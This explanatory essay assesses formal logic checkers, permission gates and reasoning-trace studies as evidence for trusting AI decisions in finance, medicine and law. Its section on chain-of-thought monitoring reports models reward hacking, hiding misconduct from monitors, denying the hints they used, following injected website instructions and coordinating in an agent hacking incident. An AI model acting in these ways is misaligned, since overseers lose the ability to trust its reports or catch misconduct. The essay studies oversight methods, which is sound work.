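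They chose the measure because their customers run chatbots that handle thousands of conversations a day and reasonably want to know how likely any given request is to end in a wrong approval. At the measured rates, 10,000 requests would produce about 1,060 approvals, 59 of them wrong, so the operator's risk is 59 in 10,000 per request. But someone who has just received an approved answer about their mortgage wants to know how likely that answer is to be wrong, and that risk is 59 in 1,060.

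That risk also depends on how often the chatbot is wrong. Suppose the checker approved valid and other answers at the same rates as in the test. About 1.3% of its approvals would be wrong if 10% of the chatbot's answers were not valid, and about 15% if 60% were not valid. A firm can't use Amazon's test to estimate its own error rate without knowing how often its chatbot's answers are valid.

### The checker against a model judge

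An alternative is to give a language model the policy document and ask it to judge the answer. An and colleagues compared their checker with several such judges and with other methods. The error among approvals in this table is calculated from their counts.

| Method | Right approvals | Wrong approvals | Soundness rate | Error among approvals | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon's checker | 169 | 10 | 99.4% | 5.6% | 14.9% |
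| Amazon's checker with one translation | 317 | 27 | 98.4% | 7.8% | 28.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 with extended thinking | 622 | 49 | 97.1% | 7.3% | 55.0% |
| SelfCheckGPT | 976 | 118 | 93.0% | 10.8% | 86.3% |
| LINC | 75 | 1 | 99.9% | 1.3% | 6.6% |

The model judge approved nearly four times as many valid answers as Amazon's checker. The error rate among its approvals was 7.3%, compared with 5.6% for Amazon's checker, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

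Most of the gap in soundness rate comes from how often the two methods approve answers. Suppose someone kept only 179 of the judge's 671 approvals, chosen at random. About 13 of those would be wrong, so the soundness rate would be 99.2% and recall would be 14.7%. These figures nearly match the Amazon checker's, and the soundness rate would pass the 99% threshold that An and colleagues set, even though discarding approvals at random adds no information about which answers are right.

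For a firm that has to explain its decisions, the checker still has advantages over the judge that the soundness rate doesn't measure. When the checker approves an answer, it lists the rules that the conclusion follows from, and an auditor can have another program repeat the proof. When it withholds approval, it can often show a counterexample, like the 15 credits.

LINC, an older system that also translates text into logic, made only one wrong approval, but it gave no verdict in 696 of the 1,689 decisions. SelfCheckGPT, which compares an answer with others sampled from a language model, classified the most answers correctly (83.8%, compared with 42.4% for Amazon's checker). Which method is best depends on how much worse a wrong approval is than a needless rejection. If a wrong approval could make someone lose their home, the more cautious methods make sense.

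The judges are also improving. The first version of *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification* (Bayless, Buliani and colleagues, 2025) used the older Claude Sonnet 3.7 as a judge, and 11.8% of its approvals were wrong, compared with 7.4% for Amazon's checker. The gap has since shrunk from about four percentage points to about two, though the test set also changed slightly. The first version also described a 99% soundness rate as "unattainable" by existing approaches. The later version dropped that claim and added LINC's rate of 99.9%.

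### Weaknesses of the test

The valid answers in ConditionalQA-logic come from an existing dataset, where human annotators wrote them. An and colleagues produced nearly all the others by editing those answers mechanically. They removed a condition, contradicted the stated answer or merged two answers that can't both be true. They acknowledge that such edits may not resemble the mistakes language models make. For example, a model might apply last year's income limit, and an edit that changes "yes" to "no" does little to test for that error.

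Mechanical editing can also produce wrong labels. For example, removing the condition "if you are over 65" doesn't make an answer incomplete if the question is about a 70-year-old. The labels may therefore be wrong for some of the ten approvals counted as errors and some of the 548 rejections counted as correct. Outsiders can't check, because the edited dataset is not public.

Amazon also measured its own product, and nearly all the authors work for AWS, although the paper declares no competing interests. As of October 2026, no independent team seems to have repeated the measurement. *VERAFI* (2025), a system for answering financial questions, borrows Amazon's method of turning policies into rules, but uses the rules to guide the model rather than to test the checker's verdicts. In *SCOPE*, Mazza and Levi (2026) cite the paper's published version, from the 2026 Computer Aided Verification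 conference, and argue that logical encodings of this kind are too restrictive for many real policies. They work for a company with a competing approach, and they didn't test Amazon's checker either.

Their objection is still worth taking seriously. Under one of their test policies, a support agent must escalate a case once the customer has raised the same unresolved problem three times. The logic only requires counting to three. The hard part is deciding whether "my router is dead" and "still no internet" are the same problem, and a solver can't help with that. Mazza and Levi use small language models to answer such narrow questions and ordinary code to do the counting. This gives more stable verdicts than asking one large model to apply the whole policy, but it doesn't prove that the verdicts are right.

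### What Amazon tells its customers

Amazon's marketing describes the product less carefully than its researchers' paper does. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails now supports Automated Reasoning checks (Preview)* (2024) promised "verifiable proof" that a model's response is accurate, from tools that are "not guessing or predicting accuracy". But language models do the translation, which is why the product has a confidence threshold.

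AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) advertises "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses". A customer would probably take this to mean that the checker recognises nearly all correct responses, or that nearly all its verdicts are right. In the paper's main test, the checker recognised 14.9% of the valid answers, and 42.4% of its verdicts were right. Of the product's figures in that test, only the soundness rate reaches 99%, and a checker can achieve that without detecting any correct responses. The announcement doesn't name the test behind its claim, so Amazon may have meant a different measurement. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds automated reasoning checks in Sydney* (2026) repeated the claim in June.

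An and colleagues partly address the low recall by letting the chatbot use the checker's feedback to revise an answer that wasn't approved, or letting a member of staff take over. On policies from six businesses, three rounds of revision raised the share of approved answers from 9% to 46%. But the 99.4% figure was measured on unrevised answers, and revision gives a wrong answer more chances to pass, as happened with VeriCoT.

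There is little evidence on revised answers. On an earlier version of the test set, up to ten rounds of revision raised the number of approvals from 55 to 123, out of 522 cases. A panel of three model judges rejected about 53 of those 123, but it also rejected most valid answers, so this isn't an error rate, and the true rate is unknown. The only comparison with human labels covered 14 questions that the documents don't answer. The checker approved a revised answer to one of them, while the four other methods approved 9 to 14.

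### When the policy is wrong, incomplete or silent

The test treats each policy document as correct. If an insurer's document gives an out-of-date income limit, the checker will approve answers that apply it, and the test won't count those approvals as wrong. If the mistake is in the policy model instead, someone can trace it to one rule and fix it for every customer at once.

An and colleagues studied vetting using Ryanair's refund policy. A general rule early in the document denies refunds to passengers who didn't travel on a flight that operated. A later section makes exceptions, for instance when the airline refused to let the passenger board. The automatic translation turned both into strict rules, so a passenger who was refused boarding was both entitled and not entitled to a refund. The checker returned "impossible" and listed the two rules, so the reviewers could see what to fix.

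The contradiction was helpful because it exposed the mistake. If the translation had left out the exception, the policy model would have been consistent. The checker would then have approved the answer "you are not eligible", and provided a proof of it, for a passenger whom the airline had turned away.

The revision took several person-hours. On 62 test questions, correct approvals rose from 11 to 20, out of 44 valid answers, and wrong approvals fell from 2 to 0. This is encouraging, but the reviewers held out only about a third of the questions while they worked, so they may have fixed the same errors the test measured. Twenty approvals without a mistake are also consistent with a true error rate as high as 14%.

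Amazon has since automated part of this work. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* (2026) describes a tool that identifies the changes a policy needs to pass the customer's own tests. It should save time, but its results depend on the tests being correct and complete. If a customer has marked a wrong answer as "valid", the tool may rewrite a correct rule to match. If no test mentions passengers whom the airline turned away, the tool cannot detect that an exception is missing.

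A policy can also omit something that matters. The AWS user guide *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* gives the example "I can submit my homework late because I have a fake doctor's note". The checker might approve this if the policy has no variable for whether a note is genuine, because "valid" covers only the parts of an answer that the policy's variables can express. The checker also does not verify what customers say about themselves. If a 50-year-old claims to be over 65, it will approve the senior discount.

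### Rules on what an agent may do

A company can instead leave the model's reasoning unchecked and limit its actions. Agents act by sending tool calls, which are structured requests to other software, such as "refund $80 on booking 417". A program between the agent and the payment system can check each request against fixed permission rules and block those that break them. Automated Reasoning checks don't block anything themselves. AWS states that they only report findings, so the customer's application has to handle bad answers.

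Suppose, in an invented example, that refunds on one booking must never exceed $200 in total. The gate allows a new refund only if:

refunds so far + new refund ≤ $200

The total starts at zero, and no permitted refund can take it above $200, so it never exceeds $200. This holds whether the agent reasoned well, reasoned badly or followed an instruction that a fraudster had hidden in an email. It also doesn't depend on whether anyone can translate the agent's argument into logic, or whether that argument affected its decision.

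The guarantee holds only if every refund goes through the gate and the gate knows the true total. If two agents each request $50 when the total is $150, and the gate checks both requests before recording either, the total will reach $250. *LEANGUARD* (2026), which uses the proof-checking language Lean to decide whether an agent's tool call is allowed, therefore limits its guarantee to the formal policy and to inputs the system can trust.

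It is also a much narrower guarantee than "the agent handles refunds correctly". The cap doesn't show that the passenger was owed a refund, and it can't make the agent pay one that is due. It also wouldn't stop the agent from telling a passenger that refunds don't exist, because it only checks payment requests.

Permission rules need vetting too. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) uses language models to write such rules from an agent's instructions, which brings back the risk of mistranslation. *Soteria* (2026), which enforces formal rules on agents while they work, reports a few hours of work on each of three sets of rules, including one for airline bookings and one for retail orders. While auditing their results, the researchers still found rules they had encoded wrongly and others that were missing.

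People find such rules hard to review. *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis* (Vatsa, Hall and Eiers, 2025) studied the rules that control who can use which files and services in a cloud system. On the hardest part of the task, reviewers judged changes to these rules correctly 39% of the time. They reached 93% when they had a summary of what the rules allowed, which software had derived formally and a language model had simplified. Amazon also uses permission rules for agents. *AutoCedar* (2026), a system for writing access rules with the help of a verifier, cites an AWS article on why the company chose the rule language Cedar for this purpose.

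These rules work best when they depend on facts that the company's own systems record, such as how much the payment system has refunded on a booking. The company may have to take a passenger's word that the airline turned them away at the gate, and a rule that depends on that fact is only as reliable as the software or person that fills in the answer.

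## Whether the stated reasoning produced the decision

A cap on refunds holds regardless of why the agent requests a refund. Relying on a model's arguments also requires assuming that the argument the model writes led to its decision. If it didn't, even fifty good arguments give little reason to expect a good decision in the next case.

### Three questions about one answer

*Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov et al., 2026) distinguishes between the accuracy of an answer, the validity of the trace behind it, and the faithfulness of that trace. The dosing case, where the rule is a half dose for kidney function below 30 and a full dose otherwise, shows how a response can have some of these properties without the others. The model recommends the full dose in each of these invented examples.

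| Answer | Trace | Faithful? | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Valid | No | The patient's value is 45. The model gives everyone the full dose and wrote the kidney argument afterwards. |
| Right | Invalid | Yes | The patient's value is 45 and her age is 40. The model chose the full dose because 45 is more than 40. |
| Wrong | Valid | Yes | The record has an old value of 45 and a new one of 22. The model overlooked the new one. |
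| Wrong | Valid | No | The record is the same, but the model favours full doses and cited the value that supports one. |
| Wrong | Invalid | Yes | The patient's value is 22. The model writes that full doses earn it better ratings. |

Both models that got the dose right will get it wrong for other patients. The one that compares kidney function with age, for instance, will give a full dose to a 20-year-old whose kidney function is 25.

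The two valid arguments for a wrong dose could be identical word for word, and a solver would accept both. The solver would reject the argument about ratings, although that is the one a supervisor most needs to read.

### School mathematics with a mechanical checker

It is hard to measure how often right answers come with invalid traces when the traces are written in ordinary prose, because any translation into logic may be wrong. Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) avoided translation in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* by using iGSM, a collection of computer-generated school mathematics problems. The program that generates each problem also records which quantities each step of a correct solution must use.

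In one problem, each manatee has 18 ilea (an ileum is part of the intestine), and each salt marsh has 3 more manatees than that. Each manatee also has as many salivary glands as the marsh has manatees. The question is how many organs the marsh has. All arithmetic is modulo 23, which means that the numbers start again at 0 after 22:

- manatees in the marsh: 3 + 18 = 21
- salivary glands per manatee: 21
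- organs per manatee: 21 + 18 = 39, which becomes 16
- organs in the marsh: 21 × 16 = 336, which becomes 14

The checker tests whether a trace defines every name before using it, uses the right quantities in each step, gets the arithmetic right and ends with the quantity in the question. If a trace added manatees instead of glands to ilea, it would still get 16, because there are 21 manatees and 21 glands, but it would fail the check for using the wrong quantity.

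The researchers trained models with 124 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards, and used only valid traces without unnecessary steps. The training problems needed up to 15 operations and the test problems needed up to 23, with 4,096 problems at each level tested.

| Operations | Right answers | Right answers with valid traces | Share of right answers with invalid traces |
|---|---|---|---|
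| 15 | 98.8% | 98.3% | 0.5% |
| 20 | 83.3% | 77.0% | 7.5% |
| 23 | 58.0% | 39.7% | 31.6% |

Correct answers to familiar problems almost always came with a valid trace, but nearly a third of correct answers to the hardest unfamiliar problems came with an invalid one. Of those 750 invalid traces, 384 passed every check of syntax and arithmetic, so the checker could identify them as invalid only by comparing them with the problem.

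Nearly all of those 384 used a wrong quantity somewhere. In 234 cases this made no difference to the value, as in the manatee example, and in 119 the model later multiplied the wrong value by zero. Errors are more likely to leave the answer unchanged when there are only 23 numbers and about 15% of answers are zero, so the 31.6% is a poor guide to the rate in other fields. The rise from 0.5% is more worrying, because nobody had trained these models on faulty traces or given them anything to hide.

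On the hardest problems, a right answer had become weak evidence of a valid trace, but passing the trace check was still good evidence that the answer was right. In the same counts, 94% of valid traces came with the right answer, compared with 32% of invalid ones. The checker tests which quantities a step uses but not how it combines them. This gap explains some of the valid traces with wrong answers, including 124 of the 132 at 20 operations.

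Puduppully and colleagues warn against extrapolating from small models and synthetic problems to leading systems. They also didn't measure faithfulness. An invalid trace may accurately record flawed reasoning that happened to reach the right answer, and a valid trace may have played no part in producing the answer.

### Traces that didn't fit the problem

The team then trained models on traces from other, unrelated problems. These models answered 81.7% of familiar problems correctly without writing a single valid trace. One model, given a problem about the bones of sharks and bass, wrote a trace about the ingredients of canned peas and canned broth. The trace ended with a value of 0, but the model answered 11, which was correct.

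Models that wrote only the answer did better, at 87.6%, than models that wrote irrelevant text, so these results don't show that irrelevant text helps a model think. Most of the familiar problems were short enough to solve without writing anything. Long problems needed a relevant trace. At 15 operations, the models with irrelevant traces fell to 19.9%, and on harder problems to about 17%, barely above the roughly 15% a model would get by always answering 0.

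The researchers trained other models on traces whose opening sentences they had replaced with a jumble of the same words and symbols. Jumbling the first 10% of sentences, rounded up to whole sentences, hardly changed accuracy, which was 60.1% on the hardest problems, compared with 58.0% for models trained on clean traces. When they jumbled 30%, accuracy at 15 operations was still 74.9%, compared with 24.7% with no trace. None of the traces could pass the checker, because the models had learned to write the jumble. The readable sentences that followed may explain much of the accuracy, but the models still benefited from traces that no person could follow from start to finish.

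A trace with no unnecessary steps can also be misleading. Models trained on iGSM usually calculate only what the question needs, which earlier researchers took as evidence of planning. But the training questions always asked for the last quantity in the chain. When Puduppully and colleagues asked about another quantity and left the rest of the problem unchanged, the share of correct answers that contained unnecessary steps rose from 0.4% to 3.7%, and from 1.3% to 9.6% in a version with more irrelevant facts. Most of the extra steps led towards the quantity in the original question, so the apparent planning was partly a pattern learned in training.

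An earlier study, *Beyond Semantics* (Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues, 2025), found an even weaker connection between traces and answers. The researchers trained models with about 380 million parameters to find paths through 30-by-30 mazes. Each training example included a log from A\*, a standard search algorithm, listing the squares it had considered and their estimated distance from the goal. A program could replay any log that a model wrote and find the first illegal move.

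One model found a legal path through 79.9% of mazes like those it had trained on, and 97.7% of these successes had a valid log. For a model trained on cave-like mazes, the figures were 56.2% and 81.1%. A model tested on searches longer than any in its training solved only 16.2% of the hardest group, and 51.8% of these successes had a valid log.

Irrelevant logs did help here. On cave-like mazes, a model trained on logs from other mazes solved 89.1%, compared with 56.2% for a model trained on correct logs. On the other kind of maze, it solved 83.3%, compared with 10.0% for a model that wrote no log. Puduppully and colleagues suggest that the results differ from those on iGSM because harder mathematics problems require more steps in sequence, whereas the new mazes only change the layout of a grid of the same size.

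Valmeekam and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to reward the models for finding a path, regardless of what their logs contained. The cave model's accuracy rose from 56.2% to 89.1%, while the share of its successes that had valid logs fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. The other model's logs stayed about 98% valid on its own kind of maze. Rewarding only results therefore doesn't ensure that logs stay valid, though it doesn't always make them less valid.

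Nobody can run a checker like these on the prose of a large commercial model. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) instead used a language model to look for illogical steps in correct answers to problems from the Putnam, a difficult university mathematics competition. The researchers then reviewed the flagged answers by hand. In one, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was asked to find every *n* for which an equation has whole-number solutions. It tried one example for *n* = 2, which failed, and then wrote that "careful examination" ruled out every *n* above 1. The answer was correct, but the trace contained no such examination. When shown the step in a separate chat, the same model classified it as invalid. Models with extended reasoning took such shortcuts about 17 percentage points less often.

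### Testing what led to an answer

Faithfulness tests compare a trace with the model's behaviour. In the most common one, a tester asks a multiple-choice question twice, the second time with a hint that favours one option. If the model switches to that option, the hint probably influenced it, and the tester looks for any mention of the hint in the trace.

Yanda Chen and others found in 2025 that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged such hints only 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Young repeated the test in *Lie to Me* (2026) on 12 openly available reasoning models, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. In the 10,276 cases where a hint changed the answer, the acknowledgement rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's training and family predicted its rate better than its size did.

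Using a keyword search, Young found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the reasoning text but only 28.6% of the final answers, so a patient or customer who sees only the final explanation would miss most of them. Young concludes that the models suppress the acknowledgement, but a keyword search can't distinguish a passing mention from an admission of influence. More careful methods are also uncertain, since three ways of classifying the same cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

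Models may also deny the influence outright. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) cites reasoning models that wrote that they saw no hints in a question while demonstrably using one. The influence can begin before a model writes any reasoning. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) cites work by Mirtaheri and Belkin, who could predict whether a model would use a hint from its internal activations alone, recorded before it had written any reasoning. Their predictions were as accurate as those of a language model that read the whole reasoning trace.

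Zaman and Srivastava, cited by Nwadike and colleagues, argue that hint tests confuse leaving something out with misrepresenting how the model reached its answer. A hint might prompt a model to try option B first, and the model might then find a good argument for B and rely on it. The trace would omit the hint but include an argument that helped produce the answer. This is a fair defence of the trace as a partial record of the reasoning, but it doesn't help an auditor who needs to know whether a drug company's name in the prompt affected the prescription.

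Nwadike and colleagues propose testing the steps directly by changing one and seeing whether the answer changes. In the dosing case, a tester could replace "45" with "22" in the trace and let the model continue. If it still concluded "full dose", the written comparison probably hadn't affected the conclusion. In 2023, Lanham and others made such changes to the traces of Claude models and found that the effect on the answer varied considerably between tasks. A hospital therefore couldn't assume that a result from mathematics problems applied to dosing.

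Hints and edited traces are artificial, so Arcuschin and colleagues also looked for unfaithfulness in answers to ordinary questions. They collected ten answers to each question in 4,834 pairs such as "Is X bigger than Y?" and "Is Y bigger than X?" When asked whether the Ajay River in India is south of a salt flat in Argentina, Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly answered no, reasoning that India is in the Northern Hemisphere. When asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it often incorrectly answered no, reasoning that "south of" means little for places on different continents. In a larger sample, it answered no to the first question 198 times out of 200 and to the second 126 times out of 200.

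Each argument looks reasonable by itself, but comparing them shows that the model dropped a reason when it no longer supported "no". A consistency check can therefore sometimes reveal unfaithfulness as well as error. For the typical model, in 18% of the pairs that failed the test, the facts stayed the same and only the argument changed. The more innocent explanation, that a change of wording makes a model recall different facts, doesn't fit those pairs.

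GPT-4o-mini failed on 13.5% of pairs, DeepSeek-R1 on 0.37%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a short reasoning budget on just two pairs. These rates are encouraging, but they cover only simple factual comparisons and one kind of unfaithfulness. A model that is wrong for a hidden reason but never contradicts itself would still pass this test. With a much larger reasoning budget, Claude's failures rose slightly because it made up reasons for answers it had previously declined to give.

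### What a monitor can learn from an imperfect trace

Detecting misconduct requires less of a reasoning trace than certifying a decision does. The trace can be invalid and incomplete, as long as it mentions the misconduct often enough to be worth reading. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) makes this case. It describes models that wrote "Let's hack" before exploiting a flaw in their training, or "I'm transferring money because the website instructed me to". A solver couldn't use either sentence in a proof, but each is a good reason to stop the model and investigate.

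They give two reasons to expect such openness. The first is that models often write out reasoning even when they don't need to. The second is that models can't do some reasoning without writing it out. Nearly all leading models are transformers, which pass information through a fixed number of layers for each piece of text. A later layer's result can reach an earlier layer only if the model writes something down and reads it back. A long enough chain of dependent steps therefore has to pass through the text, which makes it hard to plan something complicated without leaving any sign.

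Several findings support the argument from necessity. The iGSM models with irrelevant traces failed once problems became long. Puduppully and colleagues also cite Emmons and others (2025), who found that models struggle to evade a monitor on tasks that require written reasoning, and Guan and others (2026), who found most current leading models fairly, though not perfectly, monitorable. In August 2026, investigators from METR and Redwood Research read the traces of the OpenAI agents involved in the hacking of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They found agents coordinating and recruiting others into risky experiments, and one agent considering whether to sacrifice its own success for the group. However, OpenAI reported reduced monitorability in its model GPT-6 Astra in September 2026.

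The argument is weakest for short decisions. The iGSM models that wrote no trace solved every problem with up to four operations. Choosing a dose by comparing one number with 30 is easier than that, and so are many of the eligibility and refund decisions that companies want to check with logic. A model can make these decisions without writing anything, so the text includes the real reason only because the model habitually writes it. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that some dangerous actions need little reasoning, and that a harmless-looking trace is not strong evidence of safety when the task can be done without a trace.

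A long reasoning trace doesn't prove that the written reasoning produced the answer. *A Minimal Probe of Task Modeling in Language Models* (Dai and Fan, 2026) tested how far models could count identical items with reasoning switched on and off. Across 77 models, reasoning typically used 224 times as much text, but the median change in how far they could count was zero. Written reasoning helped on other tasks, where the model could name each intermediate result and find it again later.

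A monitor can help find improper payments, but it can't certify that a payment is proper. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1% of an agent's payments are improper, and a monitor flags 60% of those and 1% of the proper ones. A flagged payment then has a 38% chance of being improper, which makes it well worth an employee's time to check. An unflagged payment still has a 0.4% chance, which is less than half the original risk. Arcuschin and colleagues reach a similar view, that traces are often more useful for discounting bad answers than for certifying good ones.

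That 60% may not last. Puduppully and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Baker and others, in which models penalised for bad reasoning in their traces still cheated but wrote harmless-looking traces. They also cite Haskins and others (2026), whose models left misconduct out of the trace after training on documents that merely described a monitor. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes tracking the legibility of traces and their coverage of the reasoning as models change. This should reveal a drift into unreadable text, but a fluent cover story could score well.

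Korbak and colleagues warn that training a model to use valid reasoning steps, like other training that directly shapes the trace, can make the trace less faithful. Proof-R1 and training on arguments approved by VeriCoT both do this with a solver. Such training may well improve the reasoning, and Korbak and colleagues accept that some loss of monitorability could be worth it. But a model could also earn the reward by writing a valid argument that plays no part in how it reaches its answer. A higher share of valid steps is therefore not evidence that the steps have become more faithful, and developers who train for validity would need to test faithfulness separately.

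### From the conclusion to the action

Even when a trace is faithful, the model still has to act on its conclusion, and it may not. In the shark problem, the trace ended in 0 but the answer was 11. Valmeekam and colleagues' checker has a separate error category for a path that differs from the one found in the log. Arcuschin and colleagues found models that gave the same reasoning for both versions of a question but failed to reverse the final yes or no.

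An agent has more opportunities to depart from its conclusion, because it also chooses a tool, a recipient and an amount. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) tests explanations by changing part of a situation and checking whether the model's behaviour changes. It reports cases in which a model gave no false reason, but its trace omitted an important part of the decision, so a reader couldn't have predicted the action. A logic checker would find no error in such a trace.

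Models' decisions can also be inconsistent with the beliefs they state. Arcuschin and colleagues cite two papers from 2026. Wang and others found that models' decisions can depart from their stated confidence, and Yamin and others found systematic mismatches between beliefs and actions. For example, a loan assistant might put the risk of default at 60% and then approve the loan, although the bank's limit is 20%. Few direct measurements seem to exist of how often working agents do this, so nobody can yet reliably estimate the rate for a pharmacy or a bank.

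Comparing the action with the conclusion is easier than finding out what caused either. Nwadike and colleagues suggest replaying an agent's logged tool calls to check whether they match those described in its trace. A hospital could go further and have ordinary software build the pharmacy order from the approved conclusion, so that the model could not send a different dose. The order would then match the argument, regardless of what produced it.

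A hospital that wants to let the model send orders itself needs evidence about cases that haven't come up. It can change the kidney function in a patient's record from 45 to 22, leave everything else the same and see whether the dose halves. It can also change the manufacturer's name and see whether the dose stays the same. These tests don't rely on the trace, but they can reveal only the influences that someone thought to vary.

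## Evidence from medicine, law and public benefits

If well-formed reasoning is a sign of a good decision, the two should occur together in fields where mistakes hurt people. Researchers have compared them most often in medicine, where a published case includes a diagnosis to check the answer against. Most of these studies score the reasoning against a rubric or check whether its claims are accurate, so "good reasoning" means different things in different studies. Few test whether the reasoning is logically valid.

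### Clinical reasoning and clinical decisions

*Quantifying the Reasoning Abilities of LLMs on Real-world Clinical Cases* (Qiu, Wu et al., 2025) tested five reasoning models, released between November 2024 and January 2025, on MedR-Bench, a set of 1,453 cases from published reports. It marked the final answers against the reports and scored the reasoning separately. A grading program built on GPT-4o discarded steps that added nothing new and searched the web to check whether each remaining step was true. It used the results to give a "factuality" score, and gave a "completeness" score based on how many of the report's reasoning steps the model had covered.

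When the models had all the test results, each got more than 80% of diagnoses right, and DeepSeek-R1 got 89.8%. They did much worse at planning treatment: no model got more than 30.7% of its plans right, even though most models' treatment reasoning scored above 95% for factuality. Some of the rejected plans may have been reasonable, since doctors often treat the same disease in different ways. But the grader tried to allow for this by searching the web as well as reading the reported plan.

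At 95% factuality, all the steps in a ten-step argument would be true only about 60% of the time, assuming errors are independent. Completeness was mostly between 70% and 80%, and an argument made only of true statements can still omit the fact that rules out a treatment. The study measured whether the steps were true and the answers accurate, but not whether the reasoning was valid. Its main results compare averages, so they don't show whether the plans with better arguments were better overall.

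In *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning*, Braitsch, Schmalbrock and colleagues (2026) looked for that relation by comparing models. They gave 32 models 20 difficult blood cancer cases, each in three rounds running from the first visit to long-term treatment. The models saw a short description and had to ask for each further piece of information. Overall accuracy averaged 56.3%, and the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, reached 68.1%. For the 17 models that provided full traces, the researchers also scored the reasoning on a ten-point clinical rubric. Of these traces, 91.1% scored at least 6, a proposed threshold for high-quality reasoning.

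Braitsch and colleagues report a correlation of 0.56 between reasoning scores and accuracy, although their abstract says the scores "decorrelated" from accuracy. With only 17 models, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.8. Models with higher reasoning scores tended to be more accurate, but a high score did not guarantee a correct diagnosis. Nearly all the traces passed, while only 41.6% of last-round diagnoses across all 32 models were fully correct.

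The main problem seems to have been information the models didn't obtain. They obtained about 57% of the available information in each of the first two rounds but only 26% in the last round, which included genetic results needed to choose a treatment. The share of information a model obtained correlated at 0.69 with its accuracy. The reasoning in a trace can be good given the results obtained, and it would pass a solver's check even if a genetic test were missing, because a solver can detect that omission only if a rule requires the test.

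*Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis*, a 2026 study of ten models, found a much closer relation between diagnosis and reasoning scores, with a correlation of 0.85 over 3,033 answers. But reasoning scored highly only if it closely matched an expert panel's. A model with the wrong diagnosis is unlikely to match the experts' argument for the right one, so the two scores overlap by design. The blood cancer rubric instead rewards features such as a clear explanation and a list of alternatives. The two correlations aren't directly comparable, because one was calculated across answers and the other across models. But they suggest that reasoning scores track accuracy best when the grader already knows the right reasoning, which a hospital checking a new case doesn't.

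A model can also reach the right diagnosis with poor supporting evidence. In *Active Evidence-Seeking and Diagnostic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), one model diagnosed 49.4% of cases correctly but met a strict standard for evidence in only 42.5%. The paper concludes that about 7% of cases were correct diagnoses without the full evidence. That figure is probably a minimum, because any cases in which the model gathered the evidence but missed the diagnosis would raise it. Another model, DeepSeek-V3, often missed the diagnosis after gathering the key evidence.

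A checker that rejects incoherent arguments can also reject correct answers. *Do I Trust the AI?* (2026) describes a rare neurological case in which Gemini 2.5 Pro found the diagnosis that most of the human participants missed, but argued for it incoherently. *CLExEval* (2026) tracks the reverse failure, in which the correct diagnosis appears in the reasoning trace but not in the final answer. It also identifies answers that score above 0.8 for communication but below 0.5 for diagnosis.

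All of these reasoning scores depend on the grader. *Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2026) uses multiple-choice questions because, when a model grades the answers, the scores change with the choice of model. *AI Consilium* (2026) recommends scoring explanation, treatment, uncertainty and safety separately from diagnosis, which at least prevents a good score on one from hiding a bad score on another.

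### Opposite answers to the same legal question

In law, two good arguments can reach opposite conclusions. *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (Blair-Stanek and Van Durme, 2025) tested three leading 2024 models on 500 US federal appeals in which one judge had dissented. The researchers had a model condense each case into five paragraphs of facts and arguments, with the names changed. They then asked each model 20 times per case which side should win, using the settings that minimise randomness. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answer changed between runs on 10.6% of the questions, GPT-4o's on 43.0% and Gemini 1.5 Pro's on 50.4%.

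This study measured how consistently the models answered and how often they agreed with the court. Claude was unstable on a quarter as many questions as GPT-4o but agreed with the court no more often (52.9% versus 53.9%). High agreement would be surprising on cases that divided the judges. Still, a law firm that chose between these two models by their stability would have gained no accuracy on these questions.

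A legal expert reviewed pairs of opposite answers from the same model and found no unsound analysis. The models had weighed the arguments differently. In one case, they found a restriction on commercial speech no more extensive than necessary when they upheld it, and more extensive than necessary when they struck it down. *Caveat Lector* (2024) argues that a legal question may have several viable answers, and that someone would have to assess a human lawyer's answer too.

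So a contradiction between two legal answers doesn't prove that either was badly reasoned. But consistency matters in law for its own sake, because the outcome of a case shouldn't depend on chance. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme mention a Virginia judge who decided a custody dispute by tossing a coin. The state's supreme court removed him from office.

Cao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *SafeLawBench*, tested 20 models on multiple-choice questions based on the law of mainland China and Hong Kong. They measured accuracy and consistency, and found that more accurate models also gave more consistent answers. When they asked each question five times, though, their results also showed errors that asking again doesn't reveal:

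| Model | Right at least once in five | Right at least three times in five |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 81.7% | 81.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 85.0% | 71.0% |

Claude failed all five times on 18.3% of the questions, partly because it refused to answer some of them. It gave one or two right answers out of five on only 0.6% of the questions, compared with 14% for Llama. Repeating a question would therefore often expose Llama's mistakes but almost never Claude's.

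Some newer models still give varying results when they repeat a task. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) had three models mark Thai bar exam essays repeatedly at the least random setting. Claude Opus 4.6 gave practically identical marks each time, while the marks from Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro varied somewhat. This was a small test of consistency in marking, so it doesn't show how well any of the models would advise a client.

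### Exceptions, open terms and conflicting authorities

Classical logic, which most of the checkers in earlier sections use, never withdraws a conclusion. If a list of premises K entails C, it still entails C after someone adds a fact F:

if K ⊨ C, then K ∪ {F} ⊨ C

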